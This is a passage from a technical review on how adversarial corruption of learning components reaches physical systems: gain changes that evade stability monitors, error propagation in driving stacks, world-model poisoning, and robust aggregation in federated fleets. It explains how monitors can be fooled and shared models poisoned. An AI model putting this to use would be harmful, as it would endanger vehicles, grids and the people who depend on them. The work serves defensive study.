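$$\hat{x}_{k+1} = A\hat{x}_k + G\,(y_k - C\hat{x}_k) + Bu_k,$$

where $y_k$ is the measurement, $C$ relates it to the state and $G$ is the monitor's correction gain. The plant and the model receive the same command $u_k$, so the term $Bu_k$ cancels when we subtract one equation from the other. The estimation error $e_k = x_k - \hat{x}_k$ follows

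$$e_{k+1} = (A-GC)e_k + w_k - Gv_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the disturbance and $v_k$ the measurement noise. The feedback gain $K$ does not appear.

Suppose the plant $x_{k+1} = 1.2x_k + u_k$ has a state of 1. The correct gain of 0.9 gives a command of −0.9 and a next state of 0.3. A corrupted gain of 0.3 gives a command of −0.3 and a next state of 0.9. The monitor uses the actual command of −0.3, so it also predicts 0.9 and finds no discrepancy. It misses the error because it tests only whether the plant responded correctly to the command it received.

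### How many drifting updates a loop survives

An adversary can change the gain a little at each update, gradually pushing the loop towards instability. Eslami and Yu calculate a minimum survival time with the Bauer–Fike theorem, which limits how far eigenvalues can move when a matrix changes. If each update changes the loop matrix by an amount of size $d$, the loop cannot become unstable until at least

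$$N = \left\lfloor\frac{1-\rho}{\kappa d}\right\rfloor$$

updates after the drift begins. Here $\rho$ is the initial spectral radius, the brackets mean rounding down, and $\kappa$ is the condition number of the eigenvectors. This number is 1 when the eigenvectors are perpendicular and becomes large when some are nearly parallel.

With a spectral radius of 0.8, a condition number of 2 and a drift of 0.01 per update, the guarantee covers $0.2/(2 \times 0.01) = 10$ updates. If the condition number were 20, it would cover only one update.

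Eslami and Yu applied the bound to a simulated vehicle with front and rear steering. Its four state variables were sideways speed, rate of turn, sideways position error and roll angle, and the agent sent a new gain every second. The initial spectral radius was 0.854, the condition number was 9.62 and the loop matrix drifted by about 0.0075 per update. The bound guaranteed stability for two updates, but the loop became unstable only after 138, which took more than two minutes.

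The bound is safe but far too loose to predict when the loop will fail. A linear estimate based on how fast the largest eigenvalue initially moved was closer, but it comes with no guarantee. For a slightly different direction of drift, it predicted instability after 116 updates, and the loop lasted 149. The trend in the spectral radius can also mislead, because the radius dipped near the 55-second mark before rising towards 1.

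Drift can cause harm before the loop becomes unstable. In the scalar example, the constant push of 0.02 shifts the state by 0.2 when the loop coefficient is 0.9. If an adversary raises the coefficient to 0.99, the same push shifts the state by 2, even though the gain still passes the stability check.

### How a stable loop overshoots

An adversary can also replace the gain in a single update with one that makes the stable loop overshoot badly. Consider the loop matrix

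$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so the spectral radius is 0.9 and the loop is stable. At each step, both coordinates shrink by 10%, but the first also gains ten times the second's previous value. Starting from $(0, 1)$, the first coordinate after $k$ steps is $10k \times 0.9^{k-1}$. It rises from 0 to 10, then 18, and peaks at about 38.7 at steps 9 and 10. It doesn't fall back below 1 until step 63.

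The 10 in the corner does not affect the eigenvalues. Replacing it with 1,000 would raise the peak to about 3,874, but both matrices would still pass a stability check based on the spectral radius. When the eigenvectors are perpendicular, no deviation can exceed its initial size, even if the spectral radius is 0.99.

The Kreiss constant gives limits on the overshoot. For a loop matrix $M$ it is

$$\mathcal{K}(M) = \sup_{|z|>1}\,(|z|-1)\,\|(zI-M)^{-1}\|,$$

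where $z$ ranges over the complex numbers outside the unit circle. If $\Gamma(M)$ is the largest factor by which any initial deviation can grow, then

$$\mathcal{K}(M) \le \Gamma(M) \le e\,n\,\mathcal{K}(M),$$

where $n$ is the number of state variables and $e \approx 2.718$. For the example matrix, the constant is about 25, so the largest growth lies between 25 and 136. The actual value is about 38.7.

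Eslami and Yu tried 1,000 random gain changes on the simulated vehicle and chose the one that caused the largest overshoot. They allowed a spectral radius of up to 0.91 and a gain change of size 1, close to the original gain's 1.03. The chosen change produced the gain mentioned at the start, which keeps the loop stable but lets a deviation grow 244-fold, with the peak one second after the attack. The loop's Kreiss constant of 125.4 implies that the largest growth is between 125.4-fold and 1,364-fold.

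Because the search was random, a worse gain may exist within the same limits. The factor of 244 combines speeds, angles and distances in one measure, so the car would not necessarily move 244 times as far sideways. Eslami and Yu say an overshoot this large could take the car out of its lane or exceed the limits of its steering.

The linear model cannot show what happens once the steering reaches its limit. *Optimizing the Kreiss constant* (2019) warns that large transients can trigger nonlinear effects that make a system unstable, even when its linear model predicts that deviations will fade. A gain that passes the stability check could therefore destabilise the real vehicle.

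Physical structure partly limits the adversary. A gain affects the plant only through its commands, so with two commands and four state variables, the adversary can change the loop matrix in only 8 of its 16 dimensions. Eslami and Yu prove that the worst overshoot is finite if the spectral radius must stay below a fixed value under 1 and the gain change has a fixed maximum size. But this overshoot can grow without limit as the permitted spectral radius approaches 1, provided the adversary can produce the harmful kind of matrix.

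The adversary could also repeat the attack at later updates, causing a new overshoot each time. Eslami and Yu assume that the controller holds each gain long enough for switching to be safe. If it switched too quickly, an adversary could destabilise a plant by alternating between two gains that are each safe on their own.

Suppose one loop replaces the state $(p, q)$ with $(2q, 0)$, while another replaces it with $(0, 2p)$. Each loop has a spectral radius of zero and, on its own, brings any state to rest within two steps. But if the controller alternates between them, starting with the second, the state $(1, 0)$ becomes $(0, 2)$ and then $(4, 0)$, and it keeps quadrupling every two steps.

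According to a theorem in *Adaptive Control* (2024), switching among stable linear loops is safe if the controller holds each one for long enough. In the example, two steps are enough. Eslami and Yu simulated an agent that switches between two stable controllers. They calculated a minimum holding time of 1.30 seconds, and the loop became unstable at a holding time close to that.

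## How do errors pass from one component to the next?

The effect of a wrong parameter in one learning component often reaches the physical system through other components. For example, a self-driving car may use a perception network to estimate where other vehicles are, a planner to choose a path from those estimates, and a controller to turn the path into steering and braking.

### Error factors in a chain

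Suppose each component multiplies an incoming error by at most its Lipschitz constant. If the perception error is 0.1 and the Lipschitz constants of the planner and controller are 1.5 and 2, the error in the final command is at most $0.1 \times 1.5 \times 2 = 0.3$.

The planner and controller can also make errors of their own. If $e$ is the perception error, $e_p$ and $e_c$ are the errors that the planner and controller add, and $L_p$ and $L_c$ are their factors, the output error $y$ satisfies

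$$y \le L_c(L_p\,e + e_p) + e_c.$$

With the factors above, the bound multiplies an error by three if it starts in perception, by two if it starts in the planner and by one if it starts in the controller. A planner error of 0.05 would therefore raise the bound from 0.3 to 0.4.

### The small-gain condition

The command moves the car, which changes what the cameras record. Some of the output error can therefore return to perception. If a fifth of it returns, the total perception error is at most $0.1 + 0.2y$, and so

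$$y \le 3\,(0.1 + 0.2y) = 0.3 + 0.6y.$$

Subtracting $0.6y$ from both sides gives $0.4y \le 0.3$, so the output error is at most 0.75. The loop factor of 0.6 means that at most 60% of an error remains after one trip around the loop. The bound on the output error is 0.3 after the first pass, then 0.48, 0.588 and so on, approaching 0.75.

In general, if the chain has a factor $G$ and a share $r$ of the output error returns, the bound is

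$$y \le \frac{G\,e}{1-Gr},$$

provided that the loop factor $Gr$ is below 1. This is the small-gain condition. George Zames proved a general version in 1966 for any two stable systems in a feedback loop. For components with memory, each factor must compare whole signals over time, because an output can depend on old inputs.

An adversary who corrupts learning can change a component's factor as well as add an error, because a network's Lipschitz constant depends on its parameters. Suppose poisoning raises the planner's factor from 1.5 to 2.25. The chain alone would then turn an error of 0.1 into 0.45 instead of 0.3. In the closed loop, the loop factor would rise from 0.6 to 0.9, which raises the error bound from 0.75 to 4.5. At a planner factor of 2.5, the loop factor reaches 1 and there is no finite bound.

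When components affect each other in several ways, engineers can collect the factors in a matrix and require its spectral radius to be below 1. Checking each loop separately can miss growing errors. Suppose two learners each feed half of their error back to themselves and pass 0.6 of it to the other. Each learner's own loop has a factor of 0.5, and the loop between them has a factor of $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, so every loop is below 1. But the matrix has eigenvalues of 1.1 and −0.1, so if both learners start with an error of 1, both errors can grow by 10% at every step.

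The condition guarantees bounded errors, but errors may also stay bounded in a loop that fails it. In the worked case, the bound of 0.75 assumes that the returning error always adds to the original one. If it always opposed the original error, the output error would settle at about 0.19.

### When worst-case multiplication misleads

Physical limits can cap the effect of an error. Once a car's brakes are fully on, a perception error that calls for more braking has no effect. But these limits also restrict corrections. In the unstable plant $x_{k+1} = 1.2x_k + u_k$, the command $u_k$ must be at least a fifth of the deviation $x_k$, in the opposite direction, to stop the deviation from growing. If the command's magnitude cannot exceed 1, no controller can bring back a deviation above 5.

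Filtering reduces brief errors much more than lasting ones. If a planner averages the last ten distance estimates, a single estimate that is wrong by 2 metres shifts the average by only 20 centimetres. A poisoned network that overestimates every distance by 2 metres shifts the average by the full 2 metres. The filter's worst-case factor of 1 is therefore accurate for the lasting error but overstates the effect of the brief one tenfold.

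Redundancy can block even a very large error in one component. If three estimators output distances of 20, 20.3 and 100 metres, their median is 20.3. But if two of them were trained on the same corrupted data and both output 25 metres, the median is 25 and the error passes through.

Correlation also matters when errors add up. Ten independent random errors with a typical size of 0.1 have a typical sum of about 0.32, because many cancel. If all ten have the same sign, the sum is 1. An engineer might reasonably ignore this case for ordinary faults, but an adversary who controls shared training data may be able to align the errors.

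When a component makes switching decisions, though, multiplying Lipschitz constants may give no bound at all. The lane-keeping car that brakes hard at a threshold has no finite Lipschitz constant, so neither does any chain that contains it. Choi and colleagues represent such a car as a set of modes, such as lane keeping, passing, decelerating and parking, each of which relies on different learned models. Their adversary wants the car to stop, and can sometimes choose the car's next action.

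In lane keeping, the adversary's best choice can depend on how easy it is to fool the models used for decelerating or parking, even if lane keeping uses neither. It also depends on how the car is designed to drive. A false obstacle can cause a car designed to drive cautiously to slow down and then stop, while one designed to favour overtaking will drive around it. Choi and colleagues analyse manipulated inputs using small illustrative examples, which show why testing each model separately can miss a weakness in the whole car. They have not yet tested their method on a real vehicle.

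### Evidence from injected faults

Researchers have injected faults into simulated cars to measure how errors spread. The two studies below corrupt the data passing between components, but neither includes an adversary or an attack on learning.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, separate a component's primary errors, which it makes by itself, from propagated errors, which an earlier component triggers. In their numerical test, the rate of errors in the later component is

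$$\lambda(t) = \lambda_0 + \sum_j \alpha\beta\,e^{-\beta(t-t_j)},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the rate of primary errors and $t_j$ are the times of earlier errors upstream. Each upstream error triggers $\alpha$ further errors on average, and $\beta$ sets how quickly its influence fades. The full sum covers every upstream component.

The test had two upstream components, each making 0.2 errors per unit of time. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.3$ and a primary rate of 0.5, the later component makes about 0.62 errors per unit of time, and about a fifth of them are propagated. An upstream error's influence halves every 2.3 units of time. Error logs don't record which errors are propagated, so the method infers this from their timing. In the longest test, its average estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.28.

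Pan and colleagues then injected faults into a simulated car's camera and laser object detection, and recorded errors in the next stage, which locates the objects. They simulated clear weather, snow, rain and fog, and ran each of seven scenarios 30 times, for 200 seconds per run. The model learned from the first 180 seconds and predicted the number of errors in the last 20. It did about as well as standard reliability models when faults occurred throughout a run, and clearly better when they occurred in two separate periods.

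The model assumes that new sensor data soon override an old error. This is reasonable for a brief fault, but a poisoned parameter keeps producing new errors, which would raise the primary rate. The model also assumes that the camera and laser detectors fail independently in any given weather. If both were trained on the same poisoned data, their failures could be correlated.

A second study, *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026), measured collisions in simulations of a self-driving car crossing a junction without traffic lights while five vehicles with right of way approached from its left. The researchers altered the list of vehicles that perception passed to a simple controller, which looked for a safe gap in the traffic. They compared 9,661 runs with fault injection switched on to 8,695 baseline runs.

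Fault injection multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09, from a baseline of roughly one per hundred crossings. The effect depended on the kind of fault:

| Fault in the perception output | Odds of a collision relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 |
| Blind region | 4.92 |
| Rotated positions | 2.52 |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 |
| Delay | 1.81 |
| Distances wrong by a fixed proportion | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

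The size of a fault was a poor predictor of its effect. Rotating positions by 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, while the same rotation to the left made no significant difference. A delay of about 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Faults involving the first approaching vehicle multiplied the odds by about six, whereas faults involving the third reduced them to about a quarter of the baseline. A single worst-case factor would hide these differences, many of which probably come from the layout of this one junction.

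The frequency of faults also mattered. Nascimento and colleagues set the probability of a fault for each run or each control cycle. Probabilities of 1% and 5% did not significantly change the odds of a collision, but a probability of 50% multiplied them by 8.53. A rare random fault may do little because the next correct reading replaces it, but an adversary could try to time a rare fault for a dangerous moment.

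Nascimento and colleagues also report that the average smallest distance to another vehicle fell from 8.62 to 7.02 metres, but this result is harder to interpret. For lasting faults, the program decided once per run whether to introduce the fault, with an average probability of about 18%. Even if every such fault had reduced the distance to zero, the average would have fallen by only about 1.6 metres, but the reported fall for the lasting-fault runs was 1.73 metres. Something besides the faults probably differed between the two sets of runs. The collision results are more convincing because they change as expected with the probability of a fault.

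### Compounding errors in predicted futures

Some planners use a world model, a learned model that predicts how the surroundings will change after each possible action. The planner feeds each prediction back into the model to predict the next step, so an early error affects every later prediction.

If each step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by at most $L$, the error after $H$ steps is at most

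$$\varepsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}$$

when $L$ is not 1. With a one-step error of 0.01 and a factor of 0.9, the error stays below 0.09 over 20 steps. With a factor of 1.2, it can reach 1.87.

Errors can also build up without such a factor. Suppose a world model makes 20 predictions a second and underestimates how hard the car ahead is braking by 0.5 m/s². The predicted distance is wrong by less than a millimetre after one step, but by 4 metres after four seconds. An engineer who tested only one-step predictions would therefore think the model was very accurate.

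Liu and Papadimitratos (2026), in *Poster*, describe an attack with this aim, which they call imagination poisoning. An adversary controls some of the cars in a fleet that trains a shared world model, and tries to keep short-term predictions accurate while making the longer-term predictions that the planner uses as wrong as possible. The errors could affect safety-critical scenes in general, or appear only with a particular route, movement or other trigger. They provide a threat model, a proposed defence and a plan for testing both, but no experimental results.

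*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack in two steps. The adversary first looks for a false world model under which the planner rates harmful behaviour highly, then tries to produce that model by corrupting a limited share of the fine-tuning data. Because a planner compares many possible futures and chooses the one that looks best, it may be enough for the false model to make one dangerous manoeuvre look safe.

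Planners usually carry out only the first action and then plan again from new measurements. This discards the errors accumulated in the old prediction, but a poisoned model makes the same mistake in the new one. In the braking example, the prediction for one second ahead is off by only 25 centimetres, so the planner does eventually detect the danger, but it may then be too late to stop.

The risk survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) reports that one poisoning attack taught a video world model to leave a visible object out of its forecast. The survey also discusses an attack that alters the maps and object positions supplied to a driving world model, and notes that the tests of this attack did not include driving a vehicle. *BadDreamer* (2026) points out that driving world models depend on large collections of driving logs, which gives adversaries an opportunity for poisoning.

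Corruption can also pass between components before either operates. Robot developers use world models to generate extra training examples, and *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) demonstrates attacks on this process. The recorded demonstrations look safe to a person inspecting them, but the world model turns them into dangerous examples, and a robot that learns from these can become unsafe. The robot keeps the resulting parameter errors even if its developers later remove the world model.

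### Several learners in one system

When several components keep learning, each one changes the conditions under which the others learn. *Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms* (Bychkov, 2026) analyses a swarm of drones with three levels of learning. Each drone adjusts its controller every 20 milliseconds with a Hebbian rule, which changes connections according to the activity at both ends. A coordinator uses reinforcement learning to update the group's tactics every two seconds. A third learner adjusts the drones' learning rules every 20 seconds.

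The coordinator receives a summary computed from each drone's parameters. These summaries change as the drones learn, even if nothing outside the drones has changed. Bychkov bounds the change during one coordinator cycle by multiplying three numbers: the largest change in a drone's parameters per update, the number of updates in the cycle, and the Lipschitz constant of the summary. With updates clipped at 0.0001, 100 updates and a constant of 5, the summary can drift by at most 0.05. Without clipping, the bound is about 1.05.

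The coordinator's policy has a Lipschitz constant of 3, so a drift of 0.05 in the summary can change the probability of any action by at most 0.15. Without clipping, the same calculation gives a bound above 3, which is uninformative because a probability cannot change by more than 1.

The drift limit also restricts the drones' learning rate. To keep the drift below 0.05 without clipping, the rate would have to fall from 0.001 to about 0.00005. Making the coordinator slower doesn't help, because a slow learner benefits from waiting only if the faster part settles in the meantime. If the coordinator updated every 20 seconds instead of every two, the drones would make ten times as many updates in each cycle, and the drift limit would rise to 0.5.

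For the third learner, Bychkov starts with conditions that the lower levels must satisfy, such as a maximum change per update. The margin of a condition is the distance from the third learner's current parameters to the nearest ones that would break it. An update smaller than the smallest margin cannot break any condition. If the margins are 0.2, 0.03 and 0.01, an update of 0.004 is safe, but it may reduce the smallest margin to 0.006. A second update of that size could reduce it to 0.002, and a third might then break the condition. As the margins shrink, the system therefore has to recalculate them and make smaller updates.

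The drones and the coordinator also form a loop, because the coordinator controls how strongly the drones learn. Bychkov does not show that this loop has a factor below 1. The limits on each update and on the coordinator's signal keep the calculated error from growing without bound, but it may still oscillate or wander.

The resulting guarantee is loose, allowing a performance loss of up to 47% of the best possible reward for ten drones and about 13% for 100. These figures come from typical parameter values rather than from a simulation or flight test. They also assume, without proof, that a simpler system with fixed behaviour gives an upper limit on the real system's losses. Bychkov chooses the limit on the drones' parameters as a practical margin instead of deriving it rigorously.

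Bychkov explicitly assumes that there is no adversary and that all the drift comes from ordinary learning. The drift limit of 0.05 would still hold if someone poisoned the drones' data, as long as the clipping and the Lipschitz constant remained intact, because the calculation allows for every update pointing in the same direction. Bychkov expects much less drift than this because ordinary updates partly cancel, but an adversary would try to prevent that. The limit also covers only one coordinator cycle, so updates that kept pointing the same way could move the summary by 0.5 over ten cycles.

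## How does corruption spread when many machines learn together?

Machines of the same kind can pool what they learn, so a car can benefit from roads that only other cars have driven. Pooling also lets an adversary affect machines it has never accessed, because corrupting one participant's updates can change the parameters that all the others use. The proposed attack on a fleet's shared world model relies on this effect. How far the corruption spreads depends mainly on how the machines combine their updates.

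### One corrupted update in a fleet

In federated learning, a central server sends the current parameters to every machine, each machine computes an update from its own data, and the server merges the updates and applies the result. The machines keep their raw data, which protects privacy but also stops the server from checking the data behind an update.

Suppose ten cars share one parameter. Nine have clean data and send an update of 1, while the tenth sends 100. The server averages the updates and gets 10.9, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the parameter moves by 1.09 instead of 0.1. The server then sends the new value to all ten cars, so even the nine cars with clean data drive with a wrong parameter.

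A plain average gives one participant unlimited influence. The tenth car can make the average equal any number $t$ by sending $10t-9$. For example, an update of −59 makes the average −5, and the fleet learns in the wrong direction. Adding honest cars doesn't solve the problem, because the adversary can send a more extreme number. If the adversary keeps doing this, the shared parameter follows the corrupted-gradient recursion described earlier.

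Decentralised learning has no server. Each machine exchanges parameters with a few neighbours and combines them with its own. Suppose ten machines form a ring, nine of them start at 1, and each honest machine repeatedly averages its own value with those of its two neighbours. The tenth always reports 100. After one exchange, its neighbours hold 34. After two, they hold 45 and the next machines along hold 12. The error takes five exchanges to reach the far side of the ring, and every honest machine eventually approaches 100.

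### When trimming works

A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. In the fleet of ten cars, discarding one value at each end leaves eight updates of 1, so the result is 1, however large the false update is.

The server must trim at least as many values at each end as there are adversaries. If two cars send 100 and the server trims only one value at each end, the result is about 13.4. Honest machines must also be in the majority, because otherwise no method can recover the true model from the updates alone (Fallah, Toso and Anderson, 2025, *Adversarially Robust Multitask Adaptive Control*).

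*VISTA* (Akbari Nodehi, Mohajer and colleagues, 2026) relies on a financial incentive instead of an honest majority. The server accepts a round of updates only if they all lie close together, and it pays the participants only when it accepts, so an adversary who wants the payment has to limit the corruption. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues prove that learning then converges at the usual rate, but they assume that the errors in accepted updates average to zero. The proof therefore doesn't cover errors that consistently push the model in one direction. An adversary who doesn't care about payment could block every round by sending updates far from the others.

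Honest machines must also have similar updates. Fallah and colleagues use a standard definition that makes this precise. If $F$ is the combining rule, $G_i$ are the updates and $\bar{G}$ is the average of the honest ones, the rule is resilient with coefficient $\lambda$ when

$$\|F(G_1,\dots,G_M)-\bar{G}\| \le \lambda \max_{i,j\ \text{honest}}\|G_i-G_j\|.$$

The error is therefore at most $\lambda$ times the largest disagreement between honest machines, so it is zero if they all agree. For example, nine honest updates spread evenly from 0 to 2 have an average of 1. Adding a tenth update of either 100 or a million raises the trimmed mean to 1.125.

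As with rewards, trimming can discard rare but important data, such as updates from the only car in a fleet that drives on ice. *Tight Convergence Rates for Online Distributed Linear Estimation with Adversarial Measurements* (Roy, Halder and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 proof that filtering cannot in general avoid an error when honest machines differ.

Roy and colleagues avoid it in a simpler problem, in which each machine measures a known combination of some unknown quantities. The server keeps a running average of each machine's reports. It then adjusts its estimate in steps that depend only on whether that average is above or below what the estimate predicts, so an extreme report pushes no harder than a mild one. The estimate converges to the exact answer if, for every direction $x$ and every group $S$ of $m$ machines,

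$$\sum_{j\notin S}|a_j^\top x| > \sum_{j\in S}|a_j^\top x|,$$

where $m$ is the largest possible number of adversaries and $a_j$ describes what machine $j$ measures. In other words, no group of $m$ machines may supply half or more of the information about any direction. With one adversary and identical sensors, each quantity needs at least three sensors. The method doesn't require similar machines, but it estimates averages from linear measurements and does not train neural networks.

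### Agreement and its breakdown point

In federated learning, the server gives every machine the same parameters. Without a server, the honest machines have to reach agreement by themselves, and an adversary can send different values to different neighbours. In the ring, the machines that used plain averages eventually all agreed on the adversary's value, so agreement alone is not enough. Trimming aims to make the honest machines agree on a value within the range of their own values.

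In a sparse network, trimming can fail well before adversaries form a majority. Suppose the honest machines in the ring of ten all start at 1, and each discards the highest and lowest of three values: its own and its two neighbors'. One adversary then has no effect. But if two adversaries are on either side of an honest machine and both report 100, that machine discards its own value and one of theirs, and moves to 100. The other seven honest machines stay at 1, so the honest machines no longer agree.

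Dey, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversary-as-Agents*, analyse how agreement slows down before it fails. Their machines are nodes in a wireless network that must settle on a common value, such as a resource allocation. Each node trims its neighbours' reports and gives less weight to neighbours that have been inconsistent. The disagreement $\Delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest honest values. After each exchange it shrinks at least by the factor

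$$\rho(f) = 1-\gamma\left(1-\frac{f}{f_{\max}}\right),$$

where $f$ is the corrupted share of nodes, $f_{\max}$ is the breakdown point and $\gamma$ depends on how well connected the network is.

Two honest nodes move closer together because they average over shared honest neighbours. Corruption and trimming reduce the number of these neighbours. At the breakdown point, some pair has none left, so averaging no longer brings the two closer. The proof assumes that the number of shared honest neighbours falls linearly as corruption rises, which is why the formula for $\rho$ is linear.

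In a simulation of 60 nodes with 16 neighbours each, the predicted breakdown point was about 17.5%. With 10% of nodes corrupted, the disagreement shrank by about 5% per exchange, which implies a $\gamma$ of about 0.12. The formula then gives:

| Corrupted share | Disagreement left after one exchange | Exchanges needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | about 5 |
| 10% | 95% | about 13 |
| 15% | 98.3% | about 40 |
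| 17% | 99.7% | about 200 |
| 17.5% | 100% | never |

When 22% of the nodes were corrupted, the honest nodes in the simulation no longer agreed. Dey and colleagues also measured the breakdown point in 28 other configurations, and their predictions were typically off by 1.4 percentage points. Extra links between nodes raised the breakdown point, but by less and less as the network became better connected.

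These nodes only had to agree, but learning machines also keep updating from their own data, which pulls their parameters apart again. If learning adds 0.01 to the disagreement between one exchange and the next, the same formula limits the lasting disagreement to about 0.08 with no corruption, 0.19 with 10% and 0.58 with 15%. Machines in a decentralised fleet could therefore drift noticeably apart before corruption reaches the breakdown point.

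### Learning controllers together

Fallah and colleagues apply robust averaging to machines that each learn a controller while running. Each machine has unknown linear dynamics. It uses the indirect approach described earlier, fitting a model to its own data and designing a linear quadratic regulator from that model. It also adds small random commands to keep the data informative. Machines with similar dynamics can get a better estimate by pooling their data.

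The server must first identify which machines are similar. It keeps one model for each group and sends all the models to every machine. Each machine joins the group whose model best predicts its own record and sends an update for that model. The server combines the updates within each group using a resilient rule, such as the trimmed mean. The machines then redesign their controllers and collect a record twice as long before the next round. A machine switches permanently to a known stabilising controller if its state or gain becomes too large.

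The adversaries can send any update, but they must be a minority in every group and must not lie about which group they belong to. If they could lie, a few might join a small group and outnumber its honest members. The analysis also assumes that the first models are accurate enough to tell the groups apart.

The result is a bound on regret, which is the extra cost a machine incurs over $T$ steps compared with the best controller for its true dynamics. Leaving out constants, a slowly growing term and the effect of grouping mistakes, the expected regret is at most about

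$$\sqrt{dT\left(\frac{1}{m}+\lambda^2 n\right)} + T(1+\lambda)^2\varepsilon^2,$$

where $m$ is the number of honest machines in the group, $n$ the number of state variables and $\varepsilon$ the largest difference between honest machines' dynamics. The number $d$ depends on the numbers of states and commands. For a trimmed mean, $\lambda$ is roughly the number of adversaries divided by the number of honest machines.

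The term $1/m$ reflects the benefit of cooperation, and $\lambda^2 n$ reflects the harm from corruption. For example, suppose ten identical machines with three state variables learn together, and the rough value of $\lambda$ is exact. With no adversaries, the bound is 32% of the bound for a machine learning alone. One adversary raises it to 38%, two to 56% and three to 83%. Four raise it to 122%, a weaker guarantee than learning alone gives. A larger fleet can lower the bound, but if a fifth of the machines are always corrupt, the figure cannot fall below 43%, however large the fleet.

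The first term grows with the square root of time, but when the machines' dynamics differ, the second grows in proportion to time. The differences between machines therefore dominate the bound in a long enough run. Corruption makes this worse, because the second term roughly doubles when three in ten machines are adversaries.

Regret, a measure of control performance, grew more slowly than time in simulations of wheeled robots with 10%, 20% and 30% of the machines corrupted, as the theory predicts for similar machines. Control performance is closer to a physical effect than a model's error is, but good overall performance does not rule out a brief dangerous deviation.

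### Collisions from a shared driving policy

*Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured physical outcomes in simulation. Ten agents learned a shared policy for cars that must brake to a stop between a leading and a following vehicle. They trained in a virtual copy of a Baltimore highway, built from drone recordings. Two agents were malicious and sent false updates, with full knowledge of the system. The researchers tested the policy in more than 50,000 scenarios, leaving out those in which no driver could have avoided a crash.

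Without an attack, the shared policy avoided every collision. With plain averaging, each of eight attacks cut the no-collision rate to between 8% and 15%. An agent that learned alone, with no attack, reached 89%, so the honest cars would have been much safer learning alone than with the attacked fleet.

With the trimmed mean, the rate stayed at 100% under four attacks but fell to between 7% and 15% under the other four. All ten existing robust methods in the comparison failed under at least one attack. Reinforcement learning may be especially difficult for these methods because honest agents explore different situations, so their updates vary widely and a false one can go undetected.

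Zhang and colleagues propose a three-step defence. The server first keeps only updates that lie close to more than half of all the updates, then picks the most central of these as a reference. Finally, it averages all updates whose difference from the previous round's result is at most a set multiple of the reference's. This kept the no-collision rate at 100% under all eight attacks, and still did so when 40% of the agents were malicious. The rate dropped sharply when more than half were malicious.

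The choice of multiple matters. A multiple of 10 worked against every attack, but at 1,000 the rate fell as low as 18%, and at 0.1 it never exceeded 23% under attack. Without an attack, the rate was 100% at every setting, so testing only clean training would not reveal a bad choice. Zhang and colleagues also prove that learning with their defence approaches a point where the gradient is small, but the policy at that point may not avoid collisions.

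### Missed alarms in water systems

A participant can also follow the training procedure correctly but use false data. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* with a shared anomaly detector for water plants. They split a small working treatment plant's record of normal operation into ten periods and treated each as a separate site. This represents a utility with several plants of the same design, though real plants would probably differ more. Three sites mixed recordings of attacks or fabricated readings into their training data, which taught the detector to treat certain attacks as normal.

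The main measure was the share of targeted attacks that the detector still flagged. With plain averaging, replaying old attacks lowered this share by 11.7 percentage points. The detector's overall score did not fall, so an operator who watched only that score would have missed the damage. With the trimmed mean, the share still fell by about 5 points under three of the four kinds of false data. An update computed correctly from false data can look much like a normal one.

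Krum, which keeps only the most central update, let in no malicious updates, but the detector still lost 9.2 points because it learned from just one site in each round.

Nijsse and colleagues therefore check the training data against physical relations before accepting an update. A running pump should produce its usual flow, and a tank's level should change according to the water entering and leaving it. For example, if a tank with a base of 2 square metres takes in 3.6 cubic metres an hour and releases nothing, its level should rise by 2.5 millimetres in five seconds. Their program learns such relations from clean records and rejects a site's data if more than 1% of the rows violate any of them. It rejected none of 25 uncorrupted datasets from three water systems.

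In the hardest test, an adversary knew the relations and adjusted the false data to fit them. About 63% of the adjusted datasets passed the check. But the adjustments weakened the attack, and the check and the adjustments together removed 78% of the damage on average across five combining rules (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%). Some adjusted data would have failed an even simpler test, since a flow meter in one dataset read −62 cubic metres an hour.

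This result depends on using nine relations, which could detect 20 of the plant's 35 recorded attacks. Nijsse and colleagues started with five relations, which detected 12, and loosened the selection rules after those five missed a ten-hour attack. With five relations, the check added no statistically significant benefit beyond the weakening caused by the adjustments. In a water distribution network with fewer useful meters, the relations covered only 3 of 14 attacks.

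The check does not stop a site from training on clean data and then altering its update, so the server still needs robust averaging. A site can use a cryptographic proof, which takes about 12 seconds to compute, to show that its data obey the relations without revealing the data. The proof does not show that the site trained on those data.

The experiment measured only missed alarms. The poisoned detector did not change any water level or pump, so physical harm would still require a separate attack on the plant.

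### One charging model on sixty stations

*PHANTOM* (Haider, Chakrabortty and colleagues, 2025) measured physical effects on a simulated power grid, but its attack did not corrupt learning. Six local networks, each with ten vehicle-charging stations, used identical copies of a model that set each charger's voltage, current and power. The adversary falsified the live readings the model received, such as battery charge and local demand, while the model's parameters stayed fixed. The study therefore shows how wrong charging commands affect a grid, whatever their cause.

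The attack made charging sessions longer, lengthened queues and caused erratic swings in demand. It also disturbed the frequency of the wider grid, which normally stays close to 60 Hz. Without anomaly detection, the frequency fell by up to 0.036 Hz. Rule-based checks limited the deviation to about 0.0025 Hz, and a learned detector limited it to about 0.001 Hz. The adversary eventually learned to evade that detector completely, but only with changes too small to do much harm.

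Haider and colleagues describe the largest deviation as severe stress on the system. However, the operating limits in their study allow frequency readings to vary by up to 0.5 Hz, about 14 times that deviation. The results show that local errors can reach the wider grid, but not that they would cause a blackout.

Poisoned parameters could cause a similar disturbance without any false readings during operation. Because all sixty stations use the same model, their errors could also add up instead of partly cancelling.

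## How far can a limited attack move a trained model?

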